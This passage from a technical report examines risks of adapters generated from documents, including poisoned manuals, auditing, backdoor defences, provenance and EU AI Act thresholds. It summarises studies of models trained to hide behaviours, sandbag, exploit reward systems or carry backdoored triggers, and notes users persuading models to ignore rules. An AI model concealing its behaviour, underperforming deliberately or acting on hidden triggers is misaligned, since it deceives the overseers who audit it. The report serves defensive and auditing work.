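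Regeneration still works if the company recorded which documents went into the adapter. Without that record, an auditor would have to search the possible sets of documents, and an archive of 1,000 documents contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. Testing one document at a time for a partial match might be quicker, but nobody has measured whether a single document's adapter resembles the merged one closely enough for this to work.

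### Questioning the running model

An auditor without the adapter file can still ask the model about a specific fact, such as a tank's pressure limit. This is a good test when the auditor already suspects what the answer will be. Finding out what else the model has absorbed is much harder, and the closest evidence on whether auditors can do it comes from audits of models with hidden behaviours.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two audits from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

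AuditBench, a larger and repeatable test, consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models to avoid admitting these behaviours. An AI investigator examines each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

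The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It has another model write the openings of many texts, which the audited model then continues without the usual chat format. Results depended heavily on how the audited model had been trained. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind.

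A generated adapter is probably closer to the easier case, because it comes from a document and nobody trains it to conceal anything. But the false pressure limit appears only when someone asks about one tank, unlike AuditBench's behaviours, which can appear in many conversations.

The Internalizer might allow a more direct approach. Its hypernetwork learned to make the model recite the document on request, so an auditor could give the same instruction and examine the output. But the published figures measure accuracy when the model is given the correct text before each token. Without that text, the recitation could drift from the document after the first mistake.

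In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe what it has learned. They first fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model, each with a known behaviour. They then train one extra adapter across all the copies so that each copy correctly describes its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same questions.

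An investigator using the introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of the paper "AuditBench" reports 58.0%, so the adapter's advantage may be slight.

The descriptions can also be false or incomplete. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the introspection adapter to two models that hid their abilities, 33.0% of the responses mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the responses from models that did not hide their abilities. For a model that had learned 52 ways to exploit a reward system, the responses described 16 of these but never the aim that connected them.

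A hypernetwork could make this method faster for documents. Shenoy and colleagues had to create each training example by fine-tuning, whereas a hypernetwork can produce thousands of adapters with known source documents in under an hour. Developers could use them to train an introspection adapter that identifies an adapter's source document. This might not work well, because the introspection adapter would be attached alongside the document adapter, and Derehag found that Doc-to-LoRA adapters interfere badly with each other when an operator attaches several at once.

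### Comparing activations

An auditor who can record activations inside the running model, with and without the adapter, has more to work with than answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a base model and a fine-tuned version. They subtracted one set of activations from the other in a middle layer and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens:

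δ_j = average over texts of ( h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(base) )

Here h_j is the activation vector at token j. The texts were unrelated to the training data, so any consistent difference is a general bias from fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues translated these differences into the words they most resembled. They also added a multiple of each difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the related words included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model answer a request for a joke with text about baking methods.

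An AI investigator given the activation results was tested on 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. With five questions to each model, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. When the grading required specific details, the rates fell to 30% and 1%.

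From a similar result for the compressor adapter, the inspector would learn that the model had absorbed something about compressed air, but probably wouldn't learn about the 16-bar limit. The inspector would still know what to ask about next.

The trace comes from training on a single subject, and mixing in other text weakens it. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the investigator usually failed to identify even the subject. The sources of a merged adapter might be hard to identify for the same reason.

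It is unclear whether an adapter generated from a single document leaves a similar trace, since generating it involves no training on the document. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters interfere with unrelated questions, which suggests that they might leave one, because an adapter that affects answers on every subject should also shift activations on random text. However, part of that shift would come from the component that all the hypernetwork's adapters share. An auditor could remove much of this shared part by comparing the compressor adapter with adapters from other documents instead of with the base model alone.

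Results from AuditBench are a reason for caution. Five tools that inspect or alter activations raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest document-trained models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator was slightly less successful with these tools than with ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators often pursued false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence.

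### The number of combinations

Checking adapters one at a time isn't enough if the system can attach several together, because individually harmless adapters can be unsafe in combination. A company with n adapters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 adapters:

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

If each test of the model's behaviour took one minute, testing every pair would take 347 days. Testing every group of three, of which there are about 166 million, would take 316 years.

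Comparing the weights of every pair is much faster. Yang and colleagues calculate cosines directly from A and B, which avoids building the full matrices. For two rank-8 adapters to the same matrix,

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = sum of the entries of (B₁ᵀB₂) ∘ (A₁A₂ᵀ)

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Each matrix in brackets is only 8 by 8, while each full change in Gemma 2 2B has 21 million entries. But this shows only how similar two adapters are. No published result connects similarity between generated adapters with unsafe behaviour when they act together.

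The system's design can reduce the number of tests far more than faster arithmetic can. If the assistant attaches only one adapter to each request, 1,000 tests are enough. If a retriever selects three at a time, many possible groups will never occur, because no question would require documents as unrelated as a compressor manual, a payroll guide and a cafeteria menu. The auditor could start with the groups the retriever has already selected, if the company logged them.

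## What can a deployer do, and what do current rules require?

A deployer can best limit the harm from a bad document by keeping the source text, recording which adapter came from it, and never merging that adapter with others. These precautions take little effort and require no new research. Published methods for repairing unsafe adapters are less certain to help, because nobody appears to have tried them on adapters generated from documents. EU rules on general-purpose models require little here, because they treat a company that modifies a model as the model's provider only if the modification is very large, and an update that takes less than a second is millions of times too small.

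### Screening the manual

The compressor manual comes from a supplier, so the company first has to decide whether to convert it. A keyword filter can catch text that looks like an instruction, although it can miss a disguised one. The 16-bar line contains nothing that the filter would flag, because it is an ordinary sentence with a plausible figure.

Comparing the manual with an outside source would work better. If the supplier publishes a checksum, the company can confirm that nobody altered the file in transit, though not that the supplier typed the figure correctly. Pressure tanks normally carry a plate that shows their pressure limit. A program could list every figure in the forty pages that has a unit, and a mechanic could check the few that matter for safety against the plates on the machines, which takes much less time than reading the manual.

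A company that generates adapters for customers would face the same problem as one that offers fine-tuning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list fine-tuning services among four routes of attack, because an attacker needs only to upload data and observe the results. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it announced that automated moderation would check customers' training data for unsafe content. A document with a wrong pressure limit would pass that check, because the error is not the kind of unsafe content that moderation looks for.

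Screening also has to cover text that no person uploaded. In vSFT, for example, the adapters come partly from advice that another model wrote.

### Checking for conflicts with the base model

A conflict check would look for documents that contradict what the base model learned in training. One model writes questions about the manual, and the base model answers each question twice, with and without the relevant page in its prompt. If the two answers differ and the base model's confidence was high without the page, the system holds the document for a person to review.

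Such a check could produce many false alarms. Conflict-Aware Internalization comes closest to testing this. Its check flagged almost every question, and most of the flags were unnecessary. A check based on the model's probabilities instead of the wording of its reply might be more selective.

The check is also weakest for facts the base model doesn't know well, which are the ones an attacker could change most easily. It would probably not flag the 16-bar line.

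For obscure facts, the company could compare each important figure in the manual with the previous edition, the purchase order and the inspection reports, using a retriever to find the relevant passages. If any of them gives 10 bar, the system can show both passages to a mechanic. Nobody seems to have measured how well either comparison protects a system that uses generated adapters.

A flag doesn't show which figure is right, since a genuine correction also contradicts older information. Until someone decides which figure to trust, the company can leave the manual in the prompt, where the model can cite it.

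### Recording where an adapter came from

Once the company accepts the manual, it should create the provenance record before it attaches the adapter. A useful record might contain the following:

```
Adapter         compressor-manual-07
Document        fingerprint of the file, and where the archive keeps it
Extracted text  fingerprint of the text the hypernetwork received
Base model      name and fingerprint of the weights
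Hypernetwork    name and fingerprint of the checkpoint
Settings        chunk length, rank, scaling, generation mode
Hardware        processor type and software versions
Approval        who submitted the document and who accepted it
Readers         maintenance staff
In use          start date and end date
```

The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file. If someone changes 16 to 10 in the manual, its hash is completely different. An inspector can tell the two versions apart even if the edit changes the adapter less than rounding errors do. The record needs a separate hash for the extracted text because a PDF can contain text that a reader doesn't see on the page.

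The settings include the generation mode because Doc-to-LoRA's two modes can give slightly different results.

The provenance record shows what the adapter contained but not which users it affected, so the company also needs a log of which adapters each request used. With that log, an inspector can trace the 16-bar answer to the manual and then find everyone else who asked about the tank.

### Testing the adapted model

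The next safeguard is to test the model with the new adapter attached. The test should include questions about the safety figures in several wordings, questions on other subjects, and requests the model should refuse.

Testing an adapter takes longer than generating it but is still practical. Suppose the company uses the 330 harmful requests from the study by Qi and colleagues and 500 other questions. At about 100 tokens each, the answers would total about 83,000 tokens. In the tests of CLIK, a server running a 4-billion-weight model with adapters produced about 8,300 tokens per second, so the answers would take about ten seconds. Testing the adapters for a thousand documents would take just under three hours, plus the time to grade the answers.

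A ten-second test is reasonable for an adapter that will stay in use for a year, but too long for one that the system generates during a conversation and then discards. The company could test only a sample of those short-lived adapters.

The company should run these tests on its own base model, because results from another model may not apply. When Li and colleagues tested attacks on fine-tuned models under the same conditions, success varied greatly between models and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another stage.

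### HyperSafe

Some defences try to restore safe behaviour after an adapter has damaged it. *HyperSafe* leaves the adapted model unchanged and adds a small side network that determines whether the model should answer a request. The system runs 50 sample prompts from the model's field of use through the adapted model and averages the activations at each layer. A hypernetwork turns these averages into the weights of the side network, which is 3–4% of the main model's size. For each new request, the side network takes the main model's activations as input and produces a score between 0 and 1. The system refuses if the score is above 0.5 and otherwise lets the adapted model answer.

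The developers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on 22 datasets. They trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and tested it on the other four. They did this three times, with four different test datasets each time. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, and the hypernetwork brought it below 1% for all twelve test datasets. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by less than one percentage point, although the larger model lost about 3.5 points on two datasets.

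On two sets of harmful prompts that neither system had trained on, HyperSafe missed almost none, while Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter with 12 billion weights, missed 6.5% of one set and 6.7% of the other.

How well HyperSafe works depends on the kinds of fine-tuning it was trained on. When its developers left general-instruction datasets out of its training, the rate of harmful responses rose from 0.05% to 4.88%. They did not test it on document adapters, which change a model in a different way, so it might work less well on them too.

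Speed is another obstacle, because building a side network takes up to a minute, compared with 0.2 seconds for a document adapter. The company would also need 50 suitable prompts for each document. However, a side network built for a LoRA-tuned model worked equally well on a fully fine-tuned model trained on the same data, so a single side network might also serve many document adapters.

Even then, HyperSafe would not detect the false pressure limit, because it checks whether the request is harmful, and a mechanic's question about tank pressure is harmless.

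### LoRA-Patch

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, address backdoors in adapters from third parties. They start from a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts:

r = average h(harmful) − average h(harmless)

They compute this at each layer for the trusted base model and for the model with the suspect adapter. If b and c are the two directions, each scaled to length 1, the cosine between them shows how far the adapter has moved the refusal direction. The patch then changes the activations in the last eight layers as the model runs:

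h′ = h + 1.1 b + 0.6 o

Here o is the part of c at right angles to b, also scaled to length 1. For example, if b is (1, 0) and c is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, o is (0, 1), and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). The patch pushes mostly towards the base model's own refusal direction. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

Huo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on mathematics problems, poisoned 5% of the data, and tried five kinds of backdoor. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. These are the averages over the five:

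| Base model | Backdoor success | With the patch | Maths accuracy | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

Further training on clean data hardly helped, and the backdoor still worked 73–79% of the time on average. LoRA-Patch does much better, and the patch takes less than 20 seconds to build. But a backdoor that still works 39–50% of the time is a serious problem, so the company should detach the adapter rather than patch it.

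The patch pushes a model towards refusing, so there is little reason to expect it to stop a hidden instruction to recommend one supplier's parts. The measurement behind the patch may be more useful for document adapters. In the example that Huo and colleagues plot, a clean adapter moved the refusal direction only moderately, and all five backdoored ones moved it much further. A company could measure the same cosine for every new document adapter without having the model generate any answers. It would first need typical values from adapters it trusts, and no one appears to have published any.

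### Compliance2LoRA

Compliance2LoRA generates a safety adapter from written policies. Pathmanathan and Huang found that this worked slightly better than putting the policies in the prompt. A frozen model turns each policy into a vector. An attention network combines the vectors of the selected policies, and another network converts the result into the adapter's A and B matrices. The operator can switch a policy off by masking its vector.

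One hypernetwork can replace many separately trained models. The training data covered eight kinds of harm, including violence, self-harm and misinformation, and the policy for each can be on or off, which gives 256 combinations. Turning a policy off by masking it usually made the model less safe in that category. Adapting the rules to a customer can therefore remove a protection, so the provenance record should show which policies were active.

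Pathmanathan and Huang tested the safety adapter by itself. In the maintenance assistant, it would have to work alongside the compressor adapter, and both would change the down-projection:

W′ = W + B_safety A_safety + B_manual A_manual

Doc-to-LoRA's adapters interfere badly with one another, so the manual's adapter might weaken the safety adapter, or the safety adapter might make answers about the compressor worse. A company would have to test the two together.

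### Moving the safety prompt into the weights

Charakorn and colleagues suggest writing safety and alignment prompts into a model's weights, because these prompts differ between uses and otherwise have to stay in the context window throughout deployment. Pathmanathan and Huang's 7-billion-weight model used an average of 577 tokens per answer with a Compliance2LoRA adapter, 72% fewer than the 2,082 it used with the policies in the prompt.

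Rules written into an adapter are harder to inspect because no one can read them there. Without the source text, a reviewer can only test how closely the model follows them. A hypernetwork could write only nine of ten rules into the adapter, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the file which one was missing.

Doc-to-LoRA as released also seems poorly suited to this use, because its adapters carry instructions poorly and can spoil answers to unrelated questions.

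A model may also give a rule less priority when the rule is stored in its weights, because nothing there marks it as the operator's. If a user asks the model to ignore the rule, the model might follow that request, which is in the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this for safety rules. A cautious operator could keep the few essential rules in the prompt as text and use the adapter for long explanations and examples.

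### Who may question the adapter

Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that users could write a long private document into an adapter, which would use less memory than keeping it in the prompt. Anyone whose requests go through that adapter can then ask what the document contains. The Internalizer's hypernetwork learned to make the model recite the document on request. A deployer should therefore give the adapter the same access restrictions as the original file, even though the adapter's numbers look meaningless.

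The server should decide which adapters to attach based on the user's identity, before the model processes the question. Instructing the model not to reveal an adapter's contents is a weak substitute, because a user may persuade the model to ignore the instruction.

Generated adapters allow less precise access control than a RAG system does. A retriever can check permissions for each passage, so it can show a mechanic the service schedule and withhold a confidential price list from the same file. A single adapter made from the whole file can't be restricted this way, so the company would have to split the file by permission and generate an adapter for each part.

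Merging adapters makes access harder to control. If one adapter combines a manual for all staff, a contract for managers and a medical report for the personnel office, only someone entitled to read all three should use it, and there may be no such person.

Keeping customers' information separate depends on the same care. A service may handle requests for dozens of adapters at once, and if it attaches the wrong one, a customer could get an answer from another company's documents. The answer would look normal, and the prompt would contain none of the other company's text. Any saved results from reading a prompt must also be labeled with the adapter that was in use, so that the server doesn't reuse them for someone else. An operator could test for mix-ups by giving each test customer a document with a different invented code, then asking every account for all the codes.

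### Removing a document

Detaching an adapter is a real advantage over full fine-tuning. A server can compute the two parts of each adapted matrix separately:

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

The deployer never alters the stored weights W. To remove the manual, it stops adding the adapter's term, which restores the base model exactly. Full fine-tuning can't be undone this way because it overwrites W.

The company loses part of this advantage if it adds BA into the stored weights. According to Lelle, users commonly do this with downloaded adapters and often deploy the result after only a quick check. Because of rounding, subtracting BA later may not recover W exactly. In bfloat16, for example, adding 1 to 256 and then subtracting it gives 255. The company should therefore keep an untouched copy of the base model.

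Removing a bad document is harder if the company has merged the adapters of several documents, because it then has to rebuild the merged adapter. If it blends each new adapter into an old one as a moving average, it has to redo every update that came after the bad document.

Detaching an adapter also does not correct answers the model has already given. A mechanic may have copied 16 bar into a work order, and an agent may have saved it in its notes. If the company later converts its work orders into adapters, the new adapters will contain the same false figure, from a document that looks independent of the manual.

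To complete the removal, the company therefore looks up the manual's hash to find every adapter made from it, including copies on other machines. It detaches those adapters and clears the results saved while they were attached. It searches the request log for answers about the tank, corrects the records that repeated the wrong figure, and warns the people who received it. Then it generates an adapter from the corrected manual and asks the model about the pressure limit in several wordings.

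Most of these steps require the provenance record and the request log. Without them, the company could still detach all its adapters at once, but it would not know which answers to correct.

### Testing before release

Developers usually test a model's safety before release, using one set of weights, W. A system with generated adapters instead runs on W + H(c), where the adapter H(c) changes with the document c. If every request can include a new document, the system may answer using weights that nobody has tested.

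The developer can test the hypernetwork on a random sample of documents. If the developer generates adapters from 300 documents and finds no unsafe behaviour, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of adapters from similar documents are unsafe, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A service that makes a million adapters could still produce up to about 10,000 unsafe ones at that rate.

A random sample also gives no assurance about documents designed to cause harm, so the developer would have to write hostile documents and search for the worst result. A release report could then state which base model, hypernetwork version, document types and combinations of adapters the tests covered. Anything the tests did not cover would need its own test.

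### When does a modified model get a new provider?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet duties such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of its training content. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

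If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, a category that covers the most advanced models, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model.

The guidelines estimate compute as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor and U the share of that speed in use. They give the peak speed of an H100, a common AI processor, as 989 trillion operations per second. One H100 at full capacity would need about 34 million seconds, or 390 days, to reach the lower threshold.

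The table compares Doc-to-LoRA with that threshold, assuming the H100's speed and full use throughout:

| Activity | Operations | Share of lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one adapter in 0.21 seconds | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0000006% |
| Training the hypernetwork, 8 processors for 5 days | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| Generating 160 million adapters | 3.3 × 10²² | 100% |

A single sub-second update uses far less compute than the threshold. A very large service might generate 160 million adapters, but each one is a separate modification, and the guidelines do not require modifiers to add up the compute. The guidelines also do not mention hypernetworks, and it is debatable whether the compute used to generate an adapter counts at all. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, but an adapter leaves the base model's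 parameters frozen.

The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities. It is a worse proxy for safety, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A generated adapter might also change a model's behaviour substantially with very little compute.

A company that generates adapters from manuals can reasonably expect to stay below the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above that threshold. A stricter reading is possible because the threshold is only indicative, and Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the Commission leaves the degree of change to case-by-case assessment.

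According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), responsibility then appears to remain with the original provider, unless a company puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. The maintenance company uses the assistant internally, so this exception probably would not apply to it. It might apply to a start-up that sold the adapted model under its own brand.

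It also matters who controls the weights. If the original provider hosts the model and generates adapters for customers, the guidelines suggest that it may be the one modifying the model. Changes a provider makes to its own model after release count as part of the same model, and the provider must keep the documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess the risks continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. This requirement comes closest to addressing the gap in release-time testing, but the guidelines do not explain how to apply it to a model that changes with every request.

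A modifier that crosses the threshold would have to document only its changes and the data it used. That documentation would cover much of the provenance record described above. The guidelines do not require a modifier below the threshold to keep such a record.

### The rules in late 2026

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* adds that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has relied mainly on technical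 discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

The one-third threshold appears not to have changed by December 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but this is exactly a year after the Commission's own date, so it is probably an error rather than the date of a new edition.

The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems. They will apply to uses such as critical infrastructure and employment from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An assistant that only advises mechanics may fall outside both groups, but software that sets a compressor's pressure limit could be a safety component. According to Mondaq, the rules will cover operators of systems already in service only if the design changes significantly after those dates. It is unclear whether regularly adding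 new adapters would count as such a change.

Data protection law may matter sooner. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. If a company has converted an employee's medical report into an adapter and the model can still answer questions about it, deleting only the original file would be hard to defend as erasure. With one adapter per document, the company can delete the file and the adapter in seconds. If it has merged the report with nine other documents into one adapter, it has to rebuild that adapter without the report.
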